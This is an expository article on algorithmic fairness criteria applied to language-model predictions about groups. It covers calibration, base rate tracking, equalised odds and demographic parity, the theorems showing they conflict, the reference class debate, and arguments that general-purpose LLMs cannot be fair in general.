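# Matching language-model predictions to known facts about groups: fairness criteria, target rates and methods of correction

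## What it means for predictions to match the facts about a group

A statistical model that makes predictions about people usually outputs a risk score, a number from 0 to 1 that gives the probability of some outcome for one person, such as repaying a loan. Fairness criteria are conditions on these scores. Each criterion compares the scores that members of a group receive with what actually happened in that group, and the criteria differ in which quantities must be equal. Statisticians wrote them for models that perform one task and output one number. Language models, which developers train to continue text, now also make predictions about people when they score an applicant, write a character into a story or stand in for survey respondents.

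A criterion that links predicted probabilities to group outcomes may be hard to apply to a language model. It needs a definite probability of a definite outcome in a definite group, and a model that writes a story about a nurse doesn't directly provide any of these. Applying the criterion might also make predictions about individuals less accurate, require access to the model's internals, or cause the model to fail another criterion that seemed worth meeting.

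Here, a group is any set of people who share a characteristic, such as an age band, a sex or an occupation. An outcome is something true or false of each member (or, in a survey, the answer each one picks). The base rate is the share of members for whom the outcome is true. According to Data USA, a website that compiles US government statistics, 87.8% of US registered nurses in 2024 were women, so the base rate of women in that group is 0.878. Base rates can differ widely between groups. In 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, 43.6% of employed Americans worked in management, professional and related occupations, but only 10.2% of employed 16- to 19-year-olds did.

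### How a language model yields probabilities

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software then draws a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Before the draw, a setting called temperature can concentrate the probabilities on the most likely tokens or spread them more evenly.

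Researchers can get a probability for an outcome from a language model in three ways. The first is to read the next-token probabilities. If a prompt ends with a multiple-choice question and the model assigns 0.30 to the token "A", 0.60 to "B" and 0.10 to everything else, dividing 0.60 by the 0.90 total for A and B gives a score of 0.67 for B. The second is to ask the model to write a percentage. The third is to ask the same question many times and count the answers.

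When the answer is a single token, counting sampled answers and reading the token probabilities should give matching results at a temperature of 1, because the samples are drawn from those probabilities. A percentage that the model writes out need not match them. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) classes it as "a separate observable channel", and the two channels can differ widely. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. It answered A in all 200 separate calls, but when asked in one call to describe the distribution, it wrote 0.70 and 0.30. The gap varies by model. On the same task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 also gave the same answer every time, while GPT-5.4 gave its more common answer in 77% of calls,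 fairly close to the 70% target.

The error is in the model's probabilities rather than in the sampling. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) told a small open model that a coin lands heads with probability 0.005, but the model's next-token probability for heads was 0.678. Jang and colleagues link the problem to instruction tuning, the later stage of training that makes a model follow requests. In all three model families where they could compare, the tuned version was further from the requested distribution than the version before tuning.

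Asking a model to describe a distribution is not always more accurate than sampling its answers repeatedly, though. *BehaviorBench* (2026), a set of behavioural-science tests, found that most general-purpose models came closer to human distributions by describing them, but Centaur-70B, a model fine-tuned on psychology experiments, ranked second when sampled and last when describing. The probability a model assigns to an outcome is therefore defined only for a given method of obtaining it.

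Providers often limit the choice of method. Microsoft's documentation lists token probabilities as unsupported for its hosted reasoning models. Providers that do return them usually do so only for the few most likely tokens, which helps little when there are many possible outcomes. Asking the model to write out a distribution takes one call, but *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) estimates that a distribution over 300 airports would take 300 to 900 runs of the model to assemble from token probabilities and thousands of calls to build by counting sampled answers.

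### Three cases

The first case, income, comes from *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024). The researchers turned records from the American Community Survey, a large US household survey, into prompts. They told the model that each record described a US resident surveyed in 2018, listed ten characteristics such as age and sex, and asked whether the person's income over the past year was below or above $50,000. They calculated a risk score from the probabilities the model gave to the two answer letters, averaging over both orders of the options because models tend to favour an answer for its position. In a second version, they asked the model for a number between 0 and 1. The scores can be checked against the income in each record or, for a group, the share of its members who earned more than $50,000.

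When a model writes fiction, a single story cannot be wrong about a character's gender, because the character is invented, but a set of stories can match or miss a target rate. Jiang, Keleg and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning*, consider prompting a model 100 times with "Write a story about a nurse in the UK!" They have a second language model read each such story and label the character's gender, which they treat as having two values and acknowledge is a simplification. The share of stories about women can then be compared with a target distribution chosen by the user. The target could be the actual share of women among UK nurses, or one half if the purpose is, say, a textbook that represents men and women equally.

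In the third case, a model predicts how an age group answers a survey question. Imam (2026), in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, trained an open model on more than 12 million published answer distributions from about 40 countries. Given a question, a group and a starting distribution, normally the national result, the model predicts the share of the group choosing each option. The fact to check this prediction against is the group's published result.

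### Calibration

A set of risk scores is calibrated when, among the people who receive a given score, the outcome is true for exactly that share. In symbols, P(Y = 1 | score = r) = r for every score r that the model uses, where Y = 1 means that the outcome is true. Here is an invented set of scores for 100 people in the income case:

| Risk score | People with that score | Earned over $50,000 | Share |
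|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40 | 4 | 0.10 |
| 0.4 | 30 | 12 | 0.40 |
| 0.7 | 30 | 21 | 0.70 |
| Average 0.37 | 100 | 37 | 0.37 |

These scores are calibrated, because the first and last columns agree in every row. If the model had output 0.9 for the last thirty people, 21 of them would still have earned over $50,000, and the score would have overstated their chances. (The overall rate is realistic. Some of the models that Cruz and colleagues tested answered "above" for practically everyone, and were right 37% of the time.)

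Calibration is a weaker requirement than it seems. A model that gave all 100 people a score of 0.37 would also be calibrated, but a lender could not use its scores to tell who earns more than whom. Conversely, scores can rank people well but be badly off as probabilities, which is what Cruz and colleagues mostly found in the models of 2024. The size of the error depended heavily on how they obtained the scores. For GPT-4o mini, the average gap between score and actual share was 0.24 when they used the letter probabilities and 0.05 when they asked for a number, though asking for a number made the ranking slightly worse.

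Calibration is also specific to a population. The same scores would be too high for people with the same characteristics in a poorer country. Scores can also be calibrated for a whole population but not for the groups within it. The thirty people in the 0.7 row might be fifteen men, of whom thirteen earned over $50,000, and fifteen women, of whom eight did. Criteria that apply within each group are meant to detect this problem.

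### Group facts and individual records

Filling in that table requires a record of each person's income. A group fact is a measured rate or distribution for a whole group, such as "37% earned over $50,000", given without the individual records. Someone who has only the group fact can check only the bottom line of the table. If the hundred scores were shuffled at random among the hundred people, the average would still be 0.37 and would still match the group fact, but the scores would be worthless as predictions about individuals.

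This matters because facts about groups are much easier to get than facts about individuals. Statistical agencies collect individuals' answers to publish totals and rates, and the law often forbids them to publish the answers themselves. In the United States, according to the Census Bureau's *Title 13, U.S. Code* page, it is illegal to disclose private information that identifies a person or business. The statute, whose text is on govinfo, limits officials to using the data for statistics and bars any publication from which a reader could identify an individual's data. Imam points out that under European law, interview records are personal data and fall into a special category when they touch on health, politics or religion, which is part of the reason for training on published group results.

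Agencies do, however, release samples of individual records with the identifying details removed. Cruz and colleagues could test calibration only because the American Community Survey offers about 3.2 million such records. Researchers can also compute group facts from individual records. *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, a 2026 study of simulated survey respondents, takes individual answers to Pew Research Center surveys, weights them so that the sample resembles the US population, and computes an answer distribution for every demographic group with at least 20 respondents, including four age groups. Group facts computed this way are estimates, and they are rough for a group of 20.

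A model can predict individuals' answers well and still misrepresent the group, even when data on both are available. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) reports that such changes "can worsen distributional fit". For example, if 70% of a group agrees with a statement, a model that answers "agree" for every member is right about 70% of them. That may be the highest accuracy possible for individual predictions, but the model overstates the group's rate of agreement by 30 percentage points.

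### Two measures of distance

Two measures are commonly used to express how far a predicted distribution is from the target as a single number, and total variation distance is the easier one. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions' probabilities for each outcome: TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|. It runs from 0, when the distributions agree, to 1, when they have no outcome in common. If the target for the nurse stories is 88% women and 12% men, and a model produces 98 stories about women and 2 about men, the distance is ½(0.10 + 0.10) = 0.10, which means 10 of the 100 stories would have to change to match the target.

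*Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* gives an example with real respondents. When asked whether vaccines are safe, 70% agreed, 26% neither agreed nor disagreed and 4% disagreed, but GPT-5.4-mini predicted that all of them would agree. The distance between the predicted and actual shares across these three categories is 0.30.

Whether a distance is large depends on what information the model started with. On 100 Pew questions, Jang and colleagues measured a distance of 0.46 when GPT-4o answered as 100 separate people and 0.22 when it described the population's answers all at once. Imam's distances are far smaller, but the model there is given the national result with each question. Repeating that result for every group gave an average distance of 0.056 on held-out questions, and the trained model reduced it to 0.045. In the survey case,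 the difference between methods can therefore be as small as one or two answers in a hundred.

Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, weighs errors by ratio rather than by difference. For a target p and a model distribution q, it is KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln(p(x)/q(x)), which is zero only when the two are equal. With the nurse figures, 0.88 × ln(0.88/0.98) is about −0.095 and 0.12 × ln(0.12/0.02) is about 0.215, for a total of 0.120. If the model errs by the same ten stories in the other direction, with 78 women and 22 men, total variation distance is still 0.10, but KL divergence falls to about 0.033. It is much higher in the first case because cutting men from 12% to 2% makes them six times too rare. KL divergence is also not symmetric, so swapping target and model in the first example changes it from 0.120 to 0.070.

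If all 100 stories are about women, KL divergence is infinite because the ratio for men has a zero denominator, while total variation distance is only 0.12. This makes KL divergence awkward for comparing raw counts. Jiang and colleagues use it in training, with the target as the first argument, on the model's token probabilities, which are never exactly zero. They score the finished outputs by the average absolute difference between the rates, which equals total variation distance when there are two outcomes.

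## Calibration within groups, base rate tracking and equal error rates

When two groups have different base rates, only a perfect model can meet all of the popular fairness criteria at once. Most fairness criteria seem to be versions of the same idea, that a score should work equally well for every group, but philosophers disagree about which of the popular ones fairness requires.

### Five criteria

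In the table below, μ is a group's base rate and m is the average score of its members. Statisticians call people who have the outcome "positives" and everyone else "negatives", whether or not the outcome is good. The average score is y among a group's positives and x among its negatives. The subscripts 1 and 2 stand for two groups.

| Criterion | Condition | Outcome data needed to check it |
|---|---|---|
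| Calibration within groups | In each group, P(Y = 1 given score = r) = r for every score r in use | Each person's outcome |
| Mean calibration | m₁ = μ₁ and m₂ = μ₂ | Base rates |
| Base rate tracking | m₂ − m₁ = μ₂ − μ₁ | Base rates |
| Equalised odds | y₁ = y₂ and x₁ = x₂ | Each person's outcome |
| Demographic parity | m₁ = m₂ | None |

Calibration within groups applies the ordinary calibration condition to each group. If it fails, people with the same score can have different chances of the outcome depending on their group. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) points out that when they do, anyone using the scores has an incentive to treat those people differently. A weaker condition, predictive equity, requires only that the share of positives at each score be the same in every group, even if that share differs from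 the score. Some authors also call this weaker condition calibration, so a paper that uses the term may mean either one.

The philosopher Benjamin Eva proposed base rate tracking in 2022. This criterion allows a model's average score to be wrong, as long as the error is the same size and in the same direction in every group.

Equalised odds compares people with the same actual outcome. Kleinberg and colleagues' reason for caring about it is that negatives in the higher-scoring group have done nothing to warrant their higher scores. The version in the table concerns averages. A stricter version requires the whole spread of scores to match, and for models that answer only yes or no, the criterion becomes equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates. (A false positive is a negative whom the model predicts to be positive, and a false negative is the reverse.)

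Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, does not depend on outcomes. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, notes that even a model that predicted every outcome correctly would fail it whenever base rates differ between groups. Many researchers therefore reject it as a test of predictions. It makes more sense when the aim is equal representation rather than accuracy.

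The first three criteria run from strongest to weakest. Calibration within groups implies mean calibration, because a group's base rate is the share of positives at each score, averaged over everyone in the group, and calibration makes each of those shares equal to the score:

μ = Σ P(Y = 1 given score = r) × P(score = r) = Σ r × P(score = r) = m.

Mean calibration implies base rate tracking, because if two groups' average predictions equal their base rates, the averages differ by the same amount as the base rates. Neither implication works in reverse.

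### An example with two groups

Suppose a model predicts who earns more than $50,000 in two groups of 1,000 workers. In the younger group 200 people do, and in the older group 400 do, so the base rates are 20% and 40%. Here are five ways in which the model might assign scores:

| Scores | Calibration within groups | Mean calibration | Base rate tracking | Equalised odds | Demographic parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
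| 0.2 to all younger workers, 0.4 to all older workers | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 0.3 to all younger workers, 0.5 to all older workers | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| 0.3 to everyone | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| 0.1 or 0.6, depending on the person | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 1 to every positive, 0 to every negative | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The model in the first row bases its scores only on age group. It is still calibrated within groups, because every younger worker scores 0.2 and 20% of them earn over $50,000, while every older worker scores 0.4 and 40% of them do. A lender using these scores could not tell one younger applicant from another. The model also fails equalised odds, because an older worker scores 0.4 and a younger one 0.2 even if both earn $80,000.

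Adding 10 points to every score gives the second row. The groups' average scores are still 20 points apart, so base rate tracking holds, but now 20% of the people who score 0.3 are positives. A lender who relied on these scores would overestimate everyone's chances. A score of 0.3 for everyone is calibrated across all 2,000 workers, 600 of whom are positives, but not within either age group.

The fourth row is the most realistic. Suppose the model gives a score of 0.6 to 200 younger workers, of whom 120 are positives, and 0.1 to the other 800, of whom 80 are. In the older group, it gives 0.6 to 600 people, of whom 360 are positives, and 0.1 to the other 400, of whom 40 are. The average score among positives is 0.40 in the younger group and 0.55 in the older one, and among negatives it is 0.15 and 0.30. Older workers who earn less than $50,000 therefore score twice as high, on average, as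 younger workers who also earn less than that. More careful calibration would not remove this gap, because both scores already match the share of positives in each group.

### Why the criteria conflict

In any group, the average score combines the positives' average and the negatives' average in proportion to their numbers:

m = (1 − μ)x + μy = x + μ(y − x).

Equalised odds makes x and y the same in both groups, so the groups' average scores differ by (μ₂ − μ₁)(y − x). Base rate tracking requires this difference to equal μ₂ − μ₁. If the base rates are unequal, dividing both sides by μ₂ − μ₁ leaves y − x = 1. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so the positives must average 1 and the negatives 0, which is possible only if the model is perfect and gives every positive a score of 1 and every negative a score of 0.

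By the same formula, a model that cannot predict individual outcomes with certainty will understate the difference between groups if it gives people with the same outcome the same average score in each group. Suppose positives have an average score of 0.6 and negatives 0.2 in both age groups. The average score is then 0.28 for the younger group and 0.36 for the older group, a difference of 8 points, while the base rates differ by 20 points.

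*An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* (Stewart, Eva and colleagues, 2024) proves this theorem, which strengthens a better-known result by Kleinberg and colleagues that calibration within groups conflicts with equalised odds. The proof by Kleinberg and colleagues also uses average scores. For each group, calibration gives x + μ(y − x) = μ, where μ is the base rate and x and y are the average scores of negatives and positives. If the base rates differ, the two groups' lines cross only at x = 0, y = 1. The result holds however the scores were produced, so it applies to human judges as much as to software.

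Since base rate tracking is weaker than calibration, the newer theorem rules out more. The conflict remains even if we no longer require scores to be accurate, and require only that any error be the same for every group.

Eva has suggested that base rate tracking could compare ratios instead of differences, so that m/μ would have to be the same in every group. The model that adds 10 points to every score fails this version, because 0.3/0.2 is 1.5 and 0.5/0.4 is 1.25. Stewart and colleagues state without proof that the ratio version conflicts with equalised odds in the same way, but there is an exception. Dividing the average score by μ gives x/μ + (y − x), which can be equal across groups with different base rates only if x = 0. A model that gives 0 to every negative and 0.5 to every positive therefore meets both criteria without being perfect. This exception has little practical use, because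 the model must never give a negative a score above 0.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved a similar result for models that answer yes or no. It depends on an equation that links the false positive rate (FPR), the false negative rate (FNR) and the positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of predicted positives who really are positive:

FPR = μ/(1 − μ) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

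If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, the equation implies that their false positive rates differ unless the model makes no false positive errors or finds no positives. Suppose the model in the fourth row of the table predicts "over $50,000" for everyone who scores 0.6. The PPV is then 60% in both groups, but the false positive rates are 10% for younger workers and 40% for older ones, and the false negative rates are 40% and 10%, respectively.

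This pattern appeared in a dispute over COMPAS, a questionnaire-based system that some US courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica called it biased because it more often wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk and white defendants low-risk. Its defenders answered that each score corresponded to about the same rate of reoffending in both groups. Kleinberg and colleagues interpret this as an argument between people applying different criteria, so both sides could be right about the numbers.

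When base rates differ between groups, demographic parity is incompatible with calibration within groups, because calibration makes the groups' average scores differ. Demographic parity and equalised odds can then both hold only if positives and negatives have the same average score. For example, giving everyone a score of 0.3 satisfies both demographic parity and equalised odds, but the scores carry no information about who is positive.

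Some approaches soften the conflict without dropping a criterion completely. Stewart and colleagues mention a proposal to require calibration of the scores and equal error rates for the yes-or-no decisions based on them, so that no single output has to meet both criteria. *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms* (Nielsen and Stewart, 2024) introduces Spanning, a weaker relative of calibration that an imperfect model can meet together with equalised odds even when base rates differ.

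### How much small tolerances help

The theorems concern exact equality, which few people who use predictions would insist on. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) studied what becomes possible when false positive rates, false negative rates and PPV may each differ slightly between groups. They divided these rates into steps of one percentage point and counted the combinations that satisfied Chouldechova's equation in both groups. Across all pairs of base rates, the count rose from 3,640 when the three rates had to be equal to 199,314 when each could differ by up to 10 points. With a 5-point tolerance, many combinations worked as long as the groups' base rates were less than 20 points apart. Workable combinations were most common when both base rates were near 50%.

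They then looked for such solutions in five real datasets, covering school tests, loans, diabetes and US census records. For each combination of an outcome and a characteristic such as sex, they searched for a list of people to select that met all three conditions within a small margin. They found such a list, for at least one list length, in 29 of 32 combinations. Whether a list existed did not depend only on the gap between base rates. For long travel times in New York, base rates differed by up to 21 percentage points between racial groups, and suitable lists existed at lengths from 5% to 55% of the sample. For a Ukrainian school test in German, base rates differed by 18 points between rural and urban students, but only about 11% of students overall had the outcome, and no list length worked.

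Bell and colleagues' search program used everyone's actual outcomes to select people, so their success rate does not show that a real model could find the same lists. Bell and colleagues name finding them from people's characteristics alone as the next problem to solve. They also found that dividing people by race and sex together produces base rate differences at least as large as those from dividing them by either one alone, which leaves fewer solutions.

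The formula for average scores shows why tolerances help and why they can be too loose. Let Δ be the difference between two groups' base rates. Suppose x and y may each differ by up to e between the groups, and the difference in average scores may differ from Δ by up to t. Then y − x must be at least 1 − (e + t)/Δ in the group with the lower base rate, instead of exactly 1. If both tolerances are 5 points and the base rates are 20 points apart, y − x needs to be only 0.5. If the base rates are 10 points apart, y − x can be 0 and the conflict disappears.

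But with base rates of 20% and 30% and tolerances of 5 points, a model could meet both criteria by giving 0.225 to everyone in the first group and 0.275 to everyone in the second. These predictions would not distinguish between people in the same group, and they would halve the true difference between the groups. A 5-point tolerance is small on a scale from 0 to 1, but it is half of a 10-point difference. This is consistent with Kleinberg and colleagues' approximate theorem, under which a model can stay within the tolerances as they shrink towards zero only if the base rates are nearly equal or its predictions are nearly perfect.

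### Hedden's case for calibration

If the criteria cannot all hold, fairness may not require all of them. Hedden describes a plainly fair method of prediction and checks which criteria it fails. People receive coins at random and then go at random into room A or room B. Each coin is labeled with its true chance of landing heads, and the task is to predict who will get heads. The method uses the labeled chance as the score. It ignores the room, and no other method could be expected to do as well.

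Suppose the coins land in exactly the proportions on their labels:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 labelled 0.75, 8 labelled 0.125 | 10 labelled 0.6, 10 labelled 0.4 |
| People who get heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Average score of people who get heads | 0.6875 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people who get tails | 0.3125 | 0.48 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |

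The method fails equalised odds even though the base rates are equal, because the coins in Room A are easier to predict. Hedden tests the method against eleven criteria from the literature, including demographic parity and equal PPV, and finds that it satisfies only calibration within groups. Since the method wrongs nobody in either room, Hedden concludes that none of the other ten is necessary for fairness. One argument for calibration is that without it, the same score would be different evidence about a person depending on their group.

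One objection is that rooms, unlike races or sexes, have no history of oppression and don't influence the characteristics that a model uses. Hedden accepts this but correctly replies that a single counterexample is enough to show that a condition isn't necessary. Unequal error rates can therefore occur without unfairness, but they may still be a sign of it where group membership affects people's lives, as Hedden also allows. Another objection is that a prediction about coins can't be unfair because it has no consequences for anyone. Hedden answers that even if payoffs were attached to the predictions, no one would be treated unfairly because of their room.

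The coin example, however, gives no reason to prefer calibration to base rate tracking, which is not among the eleven criteria. The average score is 0.5 in both rooms, so the method satisfies base rate tracking. Calibration implies base rate tracking, so no example with calibrated scores can count against it. Hedden also suggests that fairness may require only predictive equity, and that the rest of calibration may be a matter of accuracy.

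Calibration can also conflict with the idea that a model should not use group membership. In a variation, the coins have no labels, but everyone in room A has a coin with a 10% chance of heads and everyone in room B has one with a 30% chance. The only way to be calibrated within both rooms is to score people by their room. Hedden would rather give up the ban on using group membership than calibration. That choice favours the model that gave each worker the base rate of their age group, so any objection to that model has to rest on something other than calibration.

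### Eva's case for base rate tracking

Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, starts from the principle that an algorithm may treat groups differently only to the extent that they really differ. Base rate tracking therefore requires the difference between groups' average scores to be no greater than the difference between their base rates, and no smaller. The second requirement matters as much as the first, because if women reoffend much less often than men, predicting similar rates for both would be unfair to women.

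Predictive equity does not provide this protection. Suppose the model that gives workers either 0.1 or 0.6 instead reports 0 for 0.1 and 1 for 0.6. Each score still corresponds to the same share of positives in both age groups, so predictive equity holds. But the groups' average scores are now 0.2 and 0.6, and the difference between them has grown from 20 points to 40. Something similar seems to happen with COMPAS. *Reevaluating COMPAS*, a workshop paper, reports that the tool meets the weak form of calibration but departs significantly from base rate tracking on all four measures the researchers tried.

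Full calibration would have prevented this exaggeration, so the harder question is whether a model can be fair without it. Eva's 2022 article describes an insurer's model that scores drivers by their credit rating alone. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, reproduces the figures:

| Drivers | Actual accident risk | Risk score |
|---|---|---|
| Young, good credit | 3/80 | 1/20 |
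| Young, bad credit | 3/80 | 1/10 |
| Old, good credit | 1/40 | 1/20 |
| Old, bad credit | 1/20 | 1/10 |

The four groups are the same size. Among drivers who score 1/20, the young are riskier than the old, so the score favors young drivers. The reverse is true among those who score 1/10. The model is not calibrated within age groups, but Eva considers it fair to both because the errors cancel out. The old and the young each have a base rate of 3/80 and an average score of 3/40, so base rate tracking holds.

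Hu doubts that many people would call this model fair. Credit ratings are unrelated to risk among young drivers, yet a young driver with bad credit gets twice the score of one with good credit. An old driver with good credit can also fairly complain of getting the same score as a riskier young driver, and it is little comfort that other old drivers get an undeserved advantage. Another weakness of the example is that the average scores are double the actual risk in both age groups, and base rate tracking does not rule out an error that both groups share. Base rate tracking remains plausible as a necessary condition, but the example shows how much it permits more clearly than it shows that calibration is dispensable.

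Eva's later paper defends base rate tracking against a 2012 proposal by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues that similar people should receive similar scores. That proposal requires a measure of how similar any two people are. Eva argues that building this measure takes a second predictive model, whose fairness would also need checking, and that equally accurate models may disagree about who is similar. Base rate tracking is easier to apply because it needs only average scores and base rates, but for the same reason it doesn't assess how individuals are treated.

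### The reference class problem

Hu's main objection to both calibration and base rate tracking is that everyone belongs to many groups, and these groups have different base rates. Philosophers have argued since the nineteenth century about which group's rate should count as an individual's probability, which they call the reference class problem, and they still don't agree on a solution. The problem casts doubt on the claim, often used to defend calibration, that it makes a score mean the same thing for members of different groups. Hellman makes this claim for equal predictive accuracy in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020).

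Hu illustrates the problem with people who all receive a score of 8 out of 10. The table gives the share of each subgroup for whom the outcome is true, and all the subgroups are the same size:

| | Male | Female |
|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% |
| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% |

Every row averages 80%, so the score is calibrated for each race, each age and each combination of the two. But it isn't calibrated by sex, since the outcome is true of 92.5% of the men and 67.5% of the women. Emily is white, 20 and female. Her chance is 80% if we judge her as a white person or a 20-year-old, 67.5% as a woman, and 70% as all three. We can't tell from calibration by race which of these figures is right for Emily, so it can't guarantee that her score means the same as someone else's.

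Base rate tracking has the same problem when people use it to support claims about individuals. Suppose someone argues that, because white and Black borrowers default at similar rates, it is unfair to score a white loan applicant as much safer than a Black applicant. They are assuming that race is the right group for estimating each applicant's risk, but income or employment history might be more informative.

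One response is to require calibration for every possible group. *The Ideals Program in Algorithmic Fairness* (Stewart 2024) shows that this requires perfect prediction, because the people an imperfect model overrates could form a group of their own, for which the model would be miscalibrated. Equalised odds for every possible division of the population requires everyone with the same outcome to have the same score, and predictive equity requires that no positive ever share a score with a negative. No real model can meet these ideals, but Stewart argues that a model which meets a criterion for more divisions is in an important sense fairer. If a model is fair by race and sex but biased against people from rural areas, correcting that bias is an improvement even if no law mentions rural areas. Multicalibration follows this approach by requiring calibration for a large collection of overlapping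 groups. Hu agrees that it can make predictions more accurate, but not that it settles what any one person's score means.

Another response is to choose the groups for moral reasons. Eva thinks race or age matters because of its social, political and historical importance, even if it isn't the best basis for estimating an individual's risk. This avoids the reference class problem, but the guarantee then covers only the group as a whole, which Hu thinks gives it much less moral weight. Hedden aims for a middle position, fairness to individuals in virtue of their group membership. Hu replies that statistics alone cannot show that a person's score is wrong because they belong to a particular group, since the same person belongs to many others.

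Hu adds a dilemma. If we don't know the right group for each person, we can't say that calibrated scores mean the same thing. If we had a general method for finding that group, we could look up its rate and would not need calibration to interpret the score. The dilemma is convincing against the claim that calibration guarantees a score's meaning, but less convincing against the more modest use of calibration to find faults, which Hu leaves open. In the example, the scores are miscalibrated by sex, which shows that they leave out information that would improve the estimates for both men and women. We can know this and correct the scores without knowing Emily's true probability or whether such a thing exists.

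How much the problem matters therefore depends on what conclusions are drawn from the scores. It is most serious when a lender uses an applicant's score to decide on a loan. When a language model estimates how an age group answered a survey question, the prediction is about the group, so nobody has to decide which group an individual should be judged by.

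## Fixing the population, the use and the output to be tested

A bank that builds a model to score its own loan applicants can check the fairness criteria on a definite list of people. The developer of a general-purpose language model has no such list, because one customer may use the model to score applicants, another to edit emails and a third to write stories. Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2025), in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, conclude that nobody can make such a model fair in general, even with better data and measurement. Their claim applies even to a single nontrivial criterion, so it goes further than the theorems about criteria that conflict with each other.

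### The impossibility argument

Anthis and colleagues point out that people who study tools for predicting reoffending usually aim for fairness in one jurisdiction, with its particular mix of ages and races. A language model learns from text rather than from a table of people and their characteristics, so its training data defines no target population. If a user describes a defendant and asks whether that person will reoffend, the model's answer draws on everything in the training text, and there is no particular set of people for whom we should expect it to be right.

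A model that is fair on one population may be unfair on another. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues, 2021) proves this for demographic parity. For any model that answers yes for some people and no for others, and any division of those people into two groups, there is a population on which the model fails as badly as possible. Half of that population consists of members of one group who get a yes, and half of members of the other group who get a no. The result for equalised odds is nearly the same. Unless a model gives everyone the same answer, is always right or is always wrong, there is a population on which the gap between the groups' false positive rates and the gap between their false negative rates average at least 50 percentage points.

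These populations are extreme. The proofs show that no useful model can be guaranteed fair for every possible population, but they don't establish how unfair a model will be on two populations that resemble each other, such as loan applicants in neighbouring states. Lechner and colleagues leave that question to future work. In their own example, a designer has data on 10,000 people from one group and 20,000 from another, and the designer's work is used at a bank branch with 80 applicants from the first group and 37 from the second. The example is slightly misleading, because demographic parity compares rates within each group, and changing only the groups' sizes does not affect those rates. The rates depend on who applies. Suppose a model approves everyone with a permanent job. If half of each group's applicants have one, the model satisfies demographic parity. At a branch where 70% of one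 group's applicants and 40% of the other's have one, it fails because the approval rates differ by 30 percentage points.

Lechner and colleagues also study the closest thing in their paper to a general-purpose model, which is a representation: a processed version of people's data that one team prepares and others use for many tasks. Suppose there are two different tasks, such as predicting who will repay a loan and who will finish a degree, and base rates differ between groups in at least one of them. No representation can allow perfect predictions for both tasks and also guarantee that every model built on it satisfies equalised odds for both, because someone could use the repayment predictions to decide university admissions, or the reverse. The theorem therefore covers deliberate misuse of the data. It doesn't rule out a fair model for each task, since a perfect prediction of repayment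 satisfies equalised odds when a lender uses it for loans.

Which traits are sensitive depends on the use. A lender should ignore an applicant's gender, but a doctor may need to know a patient's sex and whether she is pregnant, and someone who wants help with an email about sexism at work needs a model that understands gender. Removing this information to suit one use makes the model worse for the others. The number of groups to check also grows quickly when traits combine. Two sexes, four age bands and five racial groups make 40 combinations, so a survey of 2,000 people has an average of 50 in each. Adding seven religious categories reduces the average to about seven.

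Small subgroups can make a measure useless. *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on questions that combined race with socioeconomic status and gave too little information to answer. Most models correctly chose "unknown", which left few outcomes to compare, but Llama-3 often did not. One measure of the disparity between subgroups was infinite for every model except Llama-3, because favourable outcomes were too sparse and uneven.

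Finally, a system can be unfair even if each model in it is fair, a point that Anthis and colleagues credit mainly to Dwork and Ilvento (2019). Demographic parity is one example. Suppose an employer screens résumés with one model, scores interviews with another and hires the people who pass both. Each model passes half of the men and half of the women. If the same men pass both tests but women's results on the two are unrelated, the employer hires half of the men and only a quarter of the women. Modern AI products often chain models together, for example when a chatbot writes the instructions for an image generator.

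The points about shifting populations and chains of models thus rest on proofs, while the points about training text and sensitive traits, and the overall conclusion, are arguments about what is practical. Anthis and colleagues say in their limitations section that their claims "were not developed mathematically". They add that a formal analysis would depend on its assumptions, that new frameworks might avoid the difficulties, and that nobody has measured how far a model can satisfy these criteria in real use.

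### What a fixed use restores

The criteria relate scores to outcomes in the population the model is applied to, regardless of its training data. A population's absence from the training text therefore doesn't prevent a test, though it removes one reason to expect a good result.

The income test by Cruz and colleagues meets the criteria's requirements because it has a fixed set of survey respondents, one question about each and a recorded answer. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) describes how to go from testing to correction for a fixed task, even without access to a model's internals. The method asks the model to predict both the outcome and traits such as sex, then uses standard fairness algorithms to train a small classifier on those predictions. Its performance depends on how much information the predictions contain. With more training data, it levelled off, while classifiers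 that used the language model's internal representations kept improving.

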